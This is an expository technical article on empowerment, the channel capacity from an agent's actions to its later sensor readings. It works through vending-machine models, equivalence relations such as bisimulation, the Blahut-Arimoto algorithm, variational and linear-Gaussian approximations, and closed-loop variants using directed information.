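# Empowerment as channel capacity, and how it depends on the branching structure of a world model

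## What are empowerment and the branching structure of a world model?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent can determine through its actions what its sensors will read later. Formally, it is the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) because they wanted a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each task and organism. They had noticed that many of the things animals and people seek give them more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more choices. In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves does better, other things equal. Counting actions would measure options poorly, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action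 may lead to several results. Information theory can account for both.

The branching structure of a world model is the pattern of moments when the future is still open and moments when the agent's choice or a random event settles it. Two models can permit exactly the same successful histories but differ in when the outcome becomes fixed. We would expect a measure of control to be sensitive to that difference. Whether empowerment is sensitive to it depends on what it means for two models to be "the same".

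### The loop and the world model

An agent acts, the world changes, the sensors read the result, and the agent acts again. Klyubin and colleagues model this perception-action loop with three variables at each time step: the sensor, the actuator, and the rest of the system, which includes the agent's own body. The action depends on the current sensor reading, which depends only on the current state of the rest of the system. The next state of the rest of the system depends on its present state and on the action. To define empowerment, they remove the action's dependence on the sensor reading. The agent is then "free" to perform any sequence of actions, regardless of its policy, because empowerment measures what the agent could do.

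A world model is the same picture in a form that permits calculation. It has four parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a map o that gives each state s its sensor reading o(s).

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) call this construction a stochastic Moore machine in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. They leave out goals and discount factors, which they treat as belonging to the agent. Several states may give the same reading. For example, a closed box with a coin in it looks just like an empty one, but the two behave differently when opened. Much of what follows depends on such hidden differences.

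A model may be wrong. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings, from the value the agent computes with its own model, which is an approximation. The comparisons between models here use the computed value.

### Information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent can switch a lamp "on" or "off" and has a sensor that reads either "bright" or "dark". The lamp is poorly wired, so the reading matches the action only nine times in ten. How much can we learn about the action from the reading?

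The answer requires a measure of uncertainty, and Claude Shannon's entropy supplies one. For a random variable Y it is

H(Y) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

with the sum running over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. If the agent picks "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is bright half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Now let an observer learn which action the agent took. What remains is the uncertainty of a nine-to-one event, and this conditional entropy, H(Y | X), comes to about 0.47 bits. The difference is the mutual information between action X and reading Y:

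I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

This figure depends on how the agent uses its two actions. If it chooses "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is bright 82% of the time, H(Y) falls to about 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to about 0.21. If it always chooses "on", the reading carries no information about its choice, because there was no choice to carry information about. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case:

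C = max I(X; Y), over all probability distributions p(x) on the inputs.

The faulty lamp's capacity is about 0.53 bits, reached with the even split. The capacity would be 1 bit with perfect wiring and 0 if the lamp flickered regardless of the switch.

Klyubin and colleagues distinguish channel capacity from mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot by itself distinguish cause from effect. A barometer reading shares a good deal of information with tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle does not change the weather. Capacity presupposes that somebody controls the input. Salge and colleagues make this explicit with the notion of intervention. They define the channel by the probabilities of each sensor reading when the agent *sets* the action, so a correlation between action and reading is not enough.

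### Empowerment of a state

To get empowerment from capacity, let the input be a sequence of n actions and the output the sensor reading after the last of them. For an agent that starts in state s,

𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Yₙ | s), over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions and Yₙ is the sensor reading after n steps. The empowerment of a state is the most information that an agent starting there could send from its actions to its own later sensor reading. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as the potential to imprint information on the environment in a way that lets the sensors recapture it.

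Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives two examples. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two futures it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment, however many actions it has.

Control adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can tell its effects apart. A neurosurgeon may observe that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any consequence of the firing, directly or indirectly, that control contributes nothing. Klyubin and colleagues also ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the sensor records the movement of the hands, but not if it records only which page is open at the end. Whoever applies the definition chooses what counts as the sensor reading.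 For simplicity, Klyubin and colleagues use the momentary reading at the end, but they allow any function of what happens downstream of the actions, such as the whole series of readings or the contents of the agent's memory.

Empowerment also depends on the starting state. For example, a lamp might have two switches and two possible wirings. In one wiring, the left switch turns the lamp on and the right switch turns it off; in the other, the roles are reversed. With either wiring, the agent has one bit of empowerment. But if the wirings are equally likely and one averages them before computing the capacity, each switch produces light half the time and the capacity is zero. Salge and colleagues conclude more generally that empowerment can depend on distinguishing the states that alter the effect of actions. For this reason, they include the starting state in the formula and call the result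 state-dependent empowerment.

The distribution over actions that attains the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment, so a high value doesn't mean that the agent is doing anything in particular. An agent that seeks empowerment uses the value to decide which states to move towards, and it doesn't have to act according to that distribution. The formula above is the open-loop version, which fixes the whole sequence of actions before the first one takes place. Closed-loop versions let later actions depend on what happens along the way.

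### Two drinks machines

The idea of branching comes from process theory, the branch of computer science that studies when two systems behave alike. Its standard classroom example is a vending machine. *Bisimulations, Equality and Traces* (2023) sets out the pair in the notation of a process calculus, which, without the symbol that marks the end of a process, looks like this:

P = pay.(coffee + tea)

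Q = pay.coffee + pay.tea

The dot means "and then", and the plus sign marks a choice. In P the choice between coffee and tea comes after payment, while in Q it comes with payment, because there are two ways of paying and each leads to only one drink.

The notation does not specify how a choice is made or with what probability. A world model must specify both, so the two machines need more detail. Both have three actions: insert a coin, press the coffee button, and press the tea button. The customer can see only the display, which reads "ready", "paid", "coffee" or "tea". An action that does not work leaves the machine's state and display unchanged. After a drink comes out, nothing further happens.

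The *free-choice machine* has one state for each reading. The coin moves it from "ready" to "paid". The coffee button then always gives coffee, and the tea button always gives tea.

In the *coin-lottery machine*, inserting a coin puts the machine into one of two states with equal probability. Only the coffee button works in one state, and only the tea button works in the other. The display reads "paid" in both, so the customer cannot see which button works.

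Both machines allow the same successful sequences: coin, then coffee; or coin, then tea. A log of completed sales would look the same for both if it left out how often each sequence occurred and which presses failed. But the customer chooses the drink by pressing a button on the free-choice machine, whereas the draw has already determined it on the coin-lottery machine. *Topics in Concurrency* (Winskel, 2019) pairs two vending machines with a user and gives as a sample specification that the combined system always goes on to output work. A user who drinks only coffee, and works only after drinking it, meets that specification with the free-choice machine. With the coin-lottery machine, the same user gets stuck whenever the draw selects tea, which happens half the time.

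### Three ways for two models to be equivalent

Whether the two machines count as the same depends on the standard of comparison. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, arranged eleven standards from process theory in what he called the linear time – branching time spectrum, and held that the right choice depends on the application. Three relations matter for empowerment, and only two of them have a counterpart in that spectrum. For each relation, one can place the two models side by side as a single large model and check whether their starting states are related.

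**Possibility-trace equivalence** is the weakest. Two models have it if they allow the same sequences of accepted actions and readings, whatever the probabilities. It is van Glabbeek's trace equivalence with readings added. He pictures a black box that displays the current action and an observer who can only write down what appears. The free-choice and coin-lottery machines are possibility-trace equivalent. The observer's record contains only actions that the machine accepted, so pressing a dead button leaves no entry.

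**Input-output trace equivalence** takes account of probabilities and of failed attempts. It requires that, for every fixed sequence of actions, the two models give the same probability to every sequence of readings:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(y₁, …, yₙ | t, a₁, …, aₙ), for every n and every choice of actions and readings,

where s and t are the two starting states, which must themselves give the same reading. Castro and Panangaden, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study this relation, with the readings as observations, and compare it with bisimulation. The two drinks machines fail the test. After "coin, coffee button" the free-choice machine displays "paid, coffee" with certainty, whereas the coin-lottery machine displays "paid, coffee" with probability one half and "paid, paid" otherwise.

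**Bisimulation** is the strictest of the three, and compares models one step at a time. It sorts states into classes so that any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions. They give the same reading, o(s) = o(t). And for every action a and every class C, they have the same total probability of moving into C:

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | t, a), with both sums running over the states u in C.

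Two states are bisimilar if some sorting of this kind puts them in the same group. Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, credit Kim Larsen and Arne Skou with starting the study of probabilistic bisimilarity and its characterisation by tests.

A mechanical procedure finds the classes. It groups states by reading alone, then repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other group, until nothing more splits. In the two drinks machines, the three states that read "paid" start in one group: one from the free-choice machine and two from the coin-lottery machine. The first pass separates all three, because both buttons produce a drink from the free-choice state, while only one does from each coin-lottery state, and that button differs between the two. The next pass separates the two "ready" states, because the coin now leads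 them into different classes, so the machines are not bisimilar.

Bisimulation requires more than equal input-output probabilities, as the *button-lottery machine* shows. In this machine the coin leads to a single "paid" state, and the random draw happens at the first press of a button. With probability one half, the pressed button works. Otherwise no drink comes, the display still reads "paid", and from then on only the other button works. Any fixed sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of readings on this machine as on the coin-lottery machine, so the two are input-output trace equivalent. For example, the sequence coin, coffee, tea gives coffee at the second step half the time and tea at the third step the other half, on both machines. But the machines are not bisimilar, because the button-lottery machine's "paid" state, where either button has an even chance of working, matches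 neither of the coin-lottery machine's "paid" states, where one button is certain to work and the other is certain to fail.

A customer could not detect this difference, but Larsen and Skou's tests can, because they allow the experimenter to copy the machine in the middle of a run. Suppose the experimenter inserts the coin, makes two copies, and presses coffee on one and tea on the other. Copies of the coin-lottery machine always deliver exactly one drink between them, because the draw took place before the copying. Copies of the button-lottery machine draw separately, so both deliver a quarter of the time. An agent that lives inside its world cannot copy it. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) concerns POMDPs, which are decision problems in which the agent sees observations but not the underlying state. It shows that, for any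 finite number of turns, one can move all the randomness of such an environment back into its initial state, and no agent can tell the difference by acting and observing. An agent may therefore be unable, even in principle, to detect when a random outcome is settled.

Hidden states make this possible. If the coin-lottery machine's display showed which button was live, the first reading after the coin would reveal it.

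Bisimilar models are always input-output trace equivalent, because they start with the same reading, each action takes them into the same classes with the same probabilities, and the same argument applies at every later step. Input-output trace equivalent models are also possibility-trace equivalent, provided that the readings show whether the model accepted an action, as the display does here. This is because sequences with equal probabilities are possible or impossible together. Neither converse holds. The free-choice and coin-lottery machines have the same possibility traces but different input-output probabilities, and the coin-lottery and button-lottery machines have the same input-output probabilities but are not bisimilar.

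Van Glabbeek's spectrum runs from trace equivalence, the coarsest standard, which treats the most processes as equivalent, to bisimulation, the finest. The spectrum leaves out probabilities, so it doesn't include input-output trace equivalence. But failure semantics, one of the intermediate standards, can separate the original pair P and Q without probabilities. It lets the observer block particular actions and notice when the process stalls. If only coffee is unblocked after payment, Q can stall but P cannot.

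All these distinctions vanish in a model without randomness. In the later, longer version of *The Linear Time*, van Glabbeek credits David Park with observing that the entire spectrum collapses for deterministic processes, in which a given sequence of actions can lead to only one state. Branching structure therefore matters only when the same action can lead to different states.

Which of these relations guarantees that two models have equal empowerment? If having the same possibility traces were enough, empowerment would not distinguish choosing a drink from being given one. If nothing short of bisimulation were enough, empowerment could differ between models that no agent could tell apart from inside. Even for bisimulation, the guarantee needs its own argument, although bisimulation is the usual standard for simplifying a model without harm. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*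 (Rosas, 2026) describes bisimilar states as perfectly equivalent for planning, but planning there means collecting a reward that the model specifies in advance. Empowerment has no such reward. It is a maximum over ways of acting, and its value depends on which outcomes one decides to distinguish.

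## How is open-loop empowerment calculated?

Open-loop empowerment, 𝔈ₙ(s), is the capacity of a channel whose inputs are sequences of n actions, each fixed before its first action is taken. To calculate it from a world model, we write the channel as a table. Each row is a sequence, each column is a sensor reading, and each cell holds the probability P(yₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) that the sequence ends in that reading. To fill in a row, we start with all the probability on s and run the model forward, spreading the probability over the next states according to each action in turn. After n steps, we add together the probabilities of the states that give the same reading. Once the table is full, we find the distribution over rows that maximises the mutual information between row and reading.

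Because we set the actions ourselves when we run the model, the table shows what the actions cause. A table built from a log of past behaviour may not show this, and Salge and colleagues accept such data only if we can rule out that the action and the reading share a common cause, or that the reading influences the action.

The maximising distribution is used only to score the state, so the agent needs a separate policy to choose its actions. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use a planning algorithm to derive this policy from the empowerment values. The policy can react to events, unlike the action sequences used to calculate empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that a closed-loop version covering the whole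 trajectory is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, since an agent with feedback can still follow a fixed sequence.

### Worlds without randomness

In a deterministic world, every row of the table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Once we know the sequence we know the reading, so H(Yₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) = 0 and the mutual information reduces to H(Yₙ). The entropy of a variable with m possible values is at most log₂ m, and it reaches that limit when all m are equally likely. The agent can make them so: for each reachable reading, pick one sequence that produces it, and use the chosen sequences equally often. Therefore

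𝔈ₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinct readings the agent can reach in n steps).

Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which gives 5 cells (2.32 bits) for one step, 13 cells (3.70 bits) for two, and 61 cells (5.93 bits) for five. Empowerment is the same wherever the agent starts.

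Walls make empowerment depend on where the agent starts. In the same 2005 paper, the agent has the same five actions in a 10 by 10 maze, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five actions, but they reach only 11 different cells from the most confined starting cells and 46 from the most open ones. Five-step empowerment therefore ranges from log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits to log₂ 46 ≈ 5.52 bits.

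The choice of n affects what empowerment measures. One-step values in the maze, from 1 to 2.32 bits, reflect only the walls next to the agent. Ten-step values, from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, are roughly anti-correlated with a cell's average distance from all the others, which is a property of the whole maze. Salge and colleagues warn that this correlation cannot hold in general, because anything more than n steps away has no effect on the value. If n is too large, empowerment no longer distinguishes between cells. With 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so empowerment would be log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, everywhere.

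In a deterministic world, we can calculate empowerment without enumerating every action sequence. We list the states reachable after each step and remove duplicates, and in the maze that list never exceeds 100 entries. This shortcut doesn't work with noise, because each sequence then leads to a distribution over states, and two distributions are seldom exactly the same.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

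For noisy worlds the standard method is an iterative algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published in 1972. Write a for a whole action sequence and p(a) for its current probability. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with a distribution that gives every sequence some probability, usually the same to each.
2. Work out how often each reading would occur: r(y) = Σ p(a) P(y | a), summing over sequences.
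3. Score each sequence by how far its readings depart from that average: d(a) = Σ P(y | a) log₂ [P(y | a) / r(y)], summing over readings.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the value settles.

Sequences with distinctive results gain probability, and sequences whose results look like the average lose it.

Take a lamp with a one-sided fault. Switching it "off" always leaves it dark, but switching it "on" makes it bright only half the time. The first rounds go like this:

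| Round | p(on) | d(off) | d(on) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

In round 1 the lamp is bright a quarter of the time, so d(off) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. For "on", d is the average of log₂(0.5/0.25) and log₂(0.5/0.75), which is 0.208. The update therefore moves probability towards "off", the more reliable action. It stops when d is the same for both actions, at log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.322 bits, with "on" chosen 40% of the time. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) describes this as the point where the optimality conditions of the maximisation hold.

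Each round also gives bounds on the capacity. The average score under p is the mutual information, which is a lower bound, and the largest single score is an upper bound. By round 3, the lamp's capacity is known to lie between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling* (2025), which uses the algorithm to study signalling in cells, describes bounds of this sort at every iteration. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) restates Arimoto's guarantee that the mutual information never falls from one round to the next, and that the number of rounds needed grows at most in inverse proportion to the error one will tolerate. The starting distribution must give every sequence a positive probability, because a sequence that starts at zero stays there, even if it would have been useful.

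The lamp gains only about 0.01 bits from optimising the action distribution, but the gain can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2011) considers 101 actions, 100 of which have the same result. An agent that chooses uniformly transmits about 0.08 bits, because it almost never picks the action with a different result. The maximising distribution gives that action half the probability and transmits 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect on the sensor as a single "logical" action. Merging the identical rows shortens the table without changing the channel's capacity.

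### The number of sequences

With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly 10 million of ten steps, and about 30 billion of fifteen. Each extra step multiplies the number of rows by the number of actions. The calculation also has to be repeated for every state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compute empowerment for a simulated forager that cannot see from a distance whether its two food sources are full. The forager's state combines its position, energy and beliefs about the food, giving more than 90,000 possible states. For each state, they list every action sequence and run Blahut–Arimoto, typically for about 50 rounds.

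Ordinary planning avoids this by recursion, computing the value of a state from the values of its neighbours. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that empowerment can't be decomposed this way. In the maze, for example, suppose that two neighbouring cells each give access to 40 others. An agent that can step to either may then have from 40 to 80 cells within reach, depending on how much the two sets overlap, and the overlap can't be determined from the two empowerment values.

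Faster hardware extends the calculation by only a few more steps. Pinto and Ribeiro work on a communication problem whose inputs are strings of bits. Using graphics processors and shortcuts specific to that problem, they handled inputs of up to 31 bits, where earlier work had managed 17 and then 28. There are about two billion 31-bit strings, which is fewer than the number of fourteen-step sequences with five possible actions at each step.

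One can also include fewer action sequences in the calculation. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives the agent an initial budget, excludes the sequences that would exceed it, and computes the exact capacity over the rest. This is correct if the agent really has such a budget. If the budget is only meant to save computation time, the result is too low whenever including an excluded sequence would have raised the capacity.

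### Keeping a few sequences

In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv choose which sequences to keep based on their outcomes. Their agent moves in four directions on a grid with walls. They first compute empowerment over all short sequences, then group sequences with similar outcomes using the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while preserving its information about another. They keep the most typical sequence from each group. In one three-step example, 64 sequences led to 16 end states, and limiting the set to 16 sequences left exactly one for each end state.

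The agent reaches longer horizons by repeating the procedure. For fifteen steps, it examines all 1,024 five-step sequences and keeps 16. It extends each of those by every possible five-step sequence, keeps 16 of the results, and extends those in the same way. It examines 33,792 sequences in total, compared with about a billion for a full search.

In a deterministic world, the agent loses nothing by keeping only one action sequence for each end state, because how it reached a state doesn't affect where it can go next. If it must keep fewer sequences than that, it favours end states that few sequences reach. When Anthony and colleagues allowed 12 sequences instead of 16, the agent dropped the four end states that it could reach in the most ways. When allowed only four six-step sequences, it kept end states that were each reachable by only one of the 4,096 possible sequences. When each action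 had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent instead favoured sequences that ended far apart, because it was less likely to end up following one while attempting another.

A discarded sequence might also have led somewhere new ten steps later. Sixteen sequences can carry at most 4 bits, whatever the state. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that in this work they stopped using empowerment to measure how desirable a state is and instead used it to pick out interesting courses of action.

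### The variational bound

Another approach is to drop the table and learn from experience. We can write the mutual information the other way round, as H(A) − H(A | Y), where A is the action sequence and Y the final reading. The second term is the uncertainty about the sequence that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the reading. Finding that observer's probabilities takes the whole table. Mohamed and Rezende replace the ideal observer with a neural network q, the decoder, which they train on past experience to guess the sequence from the starting state and the result. Any such decoder gives a lower bound:

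I(A; Y | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log₂ q(A | Y, s)],

where E is the average over sequences and their results. The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities match the ideal observer's.

With the one-sided lamp and an even split between the actions, an ideal observer who sees "dark" gives "off" a probability of two thirds. A cruder decoder might give "on" a probability of 1 after "bright" but give each action a probability of one half after "dark". The bound would then be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits, below the true value of 0.311 bits.

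This method can be used without knowing the transition probabilities, because samples from the environment are enough to estimate the average. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting behaviour matched that of exact computation where they could do both. They also ran the method directly on images, for which a table is infeasible.

An agent compares states, however, so it matters whether the bound is equally loose in all of them. If the decoder interprets the results of actions poorly in one part of the world, that part will look less empowered than it is. Two other steps add error. Maximising the bound can make it grow indefinitely in some models, so Mohamed and Rezende limit the entropy of the action distribution, which changes the quantity they maximise. They then train another network to predict the resulting value, and its predictions can be too high as well as too low.

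### Continuous worlds

If actions and readings are real numbers and there is no noise, empowerment can be infinite, since a single real number can carry unlimited information. Rounding the numbers into bins gives a finite answer but may create false differences between states. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent on a line that moves 0.2 at a time, with positions rounded to whole numbers. At 1.5 it can reach two different bins and at 1.0 only one, although the line is the same everywhere. If the bins are too fine for the number of samples, each action appears to have its own outcome, and every state gets the maximum score.

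The linear-Gaussian approximation avoids bins. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set it out in four steps. Follow the system as it would evolve if the agent did nothing, and calculate how much a small change in each action would shift the final reading. Assume that the agent draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution. Add Gaussian noise to the sensor. Then maximise the mutual information, subject to a limit P on the total variance of the actions, called their power. When the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the problem splits into separate channels:

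𝔈ₙ(s) ≈ max ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P.

Each gain σᵢ is how much the reading changes per unit of action along one independent direction. The gains are the singular values of the matrix of sensitivities. Pᵢ is the power the agent allocates to direction i.

The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling. Suppose there are two directions, with σ² equal to 4 and 1. The agent puts all its power into the stronger direction until a little more would add the same empowerment in either. This happens at a power of 0.75, where empowerment is 1 bit. The agent splits any further power equally between the two directions. With a total power of 2.75, it puts 1.75 into the stronger direction and 1 into the weaker, which gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits. The matrix of sensitivities grows only in proportion to the horizon, so the calculation is no longer prohibitive for long sequences.

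*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to connect empowerment with a dynamical system's sensitivity to its controls, and to balance an inverted pendulum without a reward. The paper also extends the approach from the final state to whole sequences of later states. Shah and colleagues apply it to groups, from two pendulums joined by a tendon to a flock of 125 agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise, and the algorithm repeats the water-filling for each agent in turn until the solutions converge.

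The power limit is an assumption, and changing it can change which state has the higher empowerment. For example, a second state with σ² of 2.5 in both directions has 0.95 bits at a power of 0.75, less than the state above. At a power of 2.75, it has 2.15 bits, more than the state above. Salge and colleagues describe such reversals for a pendulum. They also doubt that a limit on variance suits a robot, whose motors have fixed minimum and maximum settings, but they know of no direct way to compute the capacity under limits of that kind.

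The method also misses any effect that a small action does not reveal. If a door opens only when pushed hard, its sensitivity to a gentle push is zero, so the approximation assigns no empowerment to the agent's ability to open it.

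## What changes when the agent can react to what happens on the way?

Open-loop empowerment fixes every action in advance, so it doesn't account for an agent's ability to correct its course, whereas closed-loop empowerment does. The two main definitions of closed-loop empowerment differ in what they treat as the outcome. One counts only the last sensor reading, and the other counts every reading along the way. Even in a very small world, that choice can determine whether feedback increases empowerment.

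### The visible coin

Suppose an agent faces a display that reads "ready". Its first action, whatever it is, tosses a fair coin, and the display shows "heads" or "tails". The agent then goes left or right, and the display turns red or green. After heads, left gives red and right gives green. After tails, left gives green and right gives red. There are four ways to respond to the toss:

| What the agent does | After heads | After tails | Chance of red |
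|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | red | green | ½ |
| Always right | green | red | ½ |
| Left after heads, right after tails | red | red | 1 |
| Right after heads, left after tails | green | green | 0 |

An agent that must decide in advance can only choose "always left" or "always right". Each gives red half the time, so the final colour carries no information about the choice, and open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that watches the coin can bring about either colour with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

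If the outcome is the whole record, coin and colour together, it shows which way the agent went, because "heads, red" can only follow from left and "tails, red" only from right. An agent that decides blindly between left and right therefore still sends 1 bit. Feedback cannot raise this figure, because the agent has no influence on the coin and the colour has only two values. But the blind agent cannot choose the colour, so the bit would not help it get red.

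The difficulty comes entirely from timing. Once the coin has landed, one-step empowerment is 1 bit whichever side came up, even when computed open-loop. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, distinguishes *context*, the information an agent has before its first action, from *feedback*, which arrives while it is acting. The result of the toss is feedback if empowerment is computed before the toss, and context if it is computed afterward.

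Computer security researchers studied this structure before empowerment was introduced. They ask whether a user with secret information can pass any of it to a user without clearance. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reproduces a program that Wittbold and Johnson devised in 1990. The program draws a random bit x and shows it to the cleared user, who replies with a bit y. The uncleared user then sees 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. That output alone does not reveal y, so the program satisfies an older security criterion called nondeducibility on inputs. But the cleared user knows x before replying, and so can send a 0 by replying with x or a 1 by replying with the opposite bit. The coin corresponds to x, the choice of left or right to y, and the colour to the output.

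Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to compare strategies instead of inputs. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) formalizes this by defining a system as secure if every strategy of the cleared user leaves the other user with the same set of possible views. This test ignores probabilities, so the faulty lamp that responds correctly to its switch nine times in ten would pass, because both readings are possible after either action, even though it carries 0.53 bits. Closed-loop empowerment takes probabilities into account, but it also needs the agent to choose among strategies instead of sequences of actions.

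### From a skill to the final outcome

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, make strategies the input of the channel. The agent draws a label z at the start and then follows the policy that belongs to it. They call this an option; the more common word is now *skill*. Closed-loop empowerment becomes

𝔈(s) = max I(Z; Yₙ | s), over all label distributions p(z) and all policies π(a | s′, z), where s′ is the state at the time of the action.

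The policies here have state feedback. In Gregor and colleagues' definition, a policy can also end the skill at any time, so skills can differ in length, and the outcome is the state in which the skill ends. The same formula applies to reading feedback if each action can depend only on past readings and actions. The two kinds of feedback give the same result when the coin is visible, but if the display hid the coin, only an agent with state feedback could choose the colour.

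The number of strategies grows much faster than the number of action sequences. With five actions and two possible readings at each step, a three-step strategy must specify a first action, a second action for each of two readings, and a third for each of four pairs of readings. That is seven choices, which gives 5⁷ = 78,125 strategies, compared with 125 action sequences. A four-step strategy involves fifteen choices, which gives 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, strategies. Listing them all is feasible only for the smallest problems.

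Gregor and colleagues learn a limited set of skills instead. Their first algorithm uses Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound, but the decoder now predicts the skill's label from the state where the skill ended. The agent's reward is large when that prediction is confident and correct, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policies to earn it. In a grid where the agent was pushed at random after one step in five, thirty skills learned this way led the agent to different, compact parts of the grid.

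The method teaches the agent to avoid unfamiliar places, because when a skill first leads to one, the decoder has not yet learned to recognise the skill from that result and the reward is low. Gregor and colleagues also found the algorithm hard to train with neural networks. The information that the learned skills transmit is therefore a lower bound on the capacity, and may be well below it.

### From actions to the whole sequence of readings

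When an agent reacts to its readings, the mutual information between its actions and readings no longer measures its influence. Suppose a display shows the result of a fair coin toss and the agent presses the button with the matching label, but the buttons aren't connected to anything. The actions and readings share 1 bit, all of which came from the coin to the agent.

James Massey's *directed information*, from 1990, separates the two directions of influence. For n actions and n readings it is

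I(A₁…Aₙ → Y₁…Yₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), summing over i from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next reading when the earlier readings are already known. The term for reading i excludes actions taken after that reading, so the agent's reactions to it do not count as influence on it. With the unconnected button, every term is zero.

Directed information is never negative and never more than the mutual information. The mutual information is the sum of the directed information from actions to readings and the directed information from readings to later actions, a conservation law that Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) recall in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. With the unconnected button, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Without feedback, the second term is zero, so the directed information from actions to readings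 equals the mutual information.

Capdepuy's thesis uses this quantity to define closed-loop empowerment:

𝔈(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ → Y₁…Yₙ | s), over all policies p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Each action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far, and the policy may randomise. Abel and colleagues adopt this definition. They treat an agent as a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the next action, and they take the maximum over any chosen set of such agents.

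They also generalise directed information, because Massey's formula requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. For actions a to b and readings c to d, their version is

I(A_a…A_b → Y_c…Y_d) = Σ I(A_a, …, A_min(b,i) ; Yᵢ | A₁, …, A_a₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), summing over i from max(a, c) to d.

This lets us measure, for example, how much actions 3 to 5 influence readings 6 to 10. Conditioning on what came earlier removes dependence between the two windows that comes from their shared past. Abel and colleagues use the same quantity in the opposite direction, from observations to actions, to define an agent's *plasticity*. They prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, because the information that the agent and environment exchange is divided between the two.

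Narrowing the window to the last reading does not recover the final-outcome definition, because the one remaining term, I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁), is still conditioned on the earlier readings. With the visible coin, an agent that goes left or right blindly scores 1 bit on this measure, although the colour alone carries no information about its choice. Capdepuy's closed-loop formula for a final outcome conditions on the intermediate state and also gives 1 bit. Neither formula measures whether the agent can choose the colour. Measuring that requires a skill as the input and the colour alone as the outcome.

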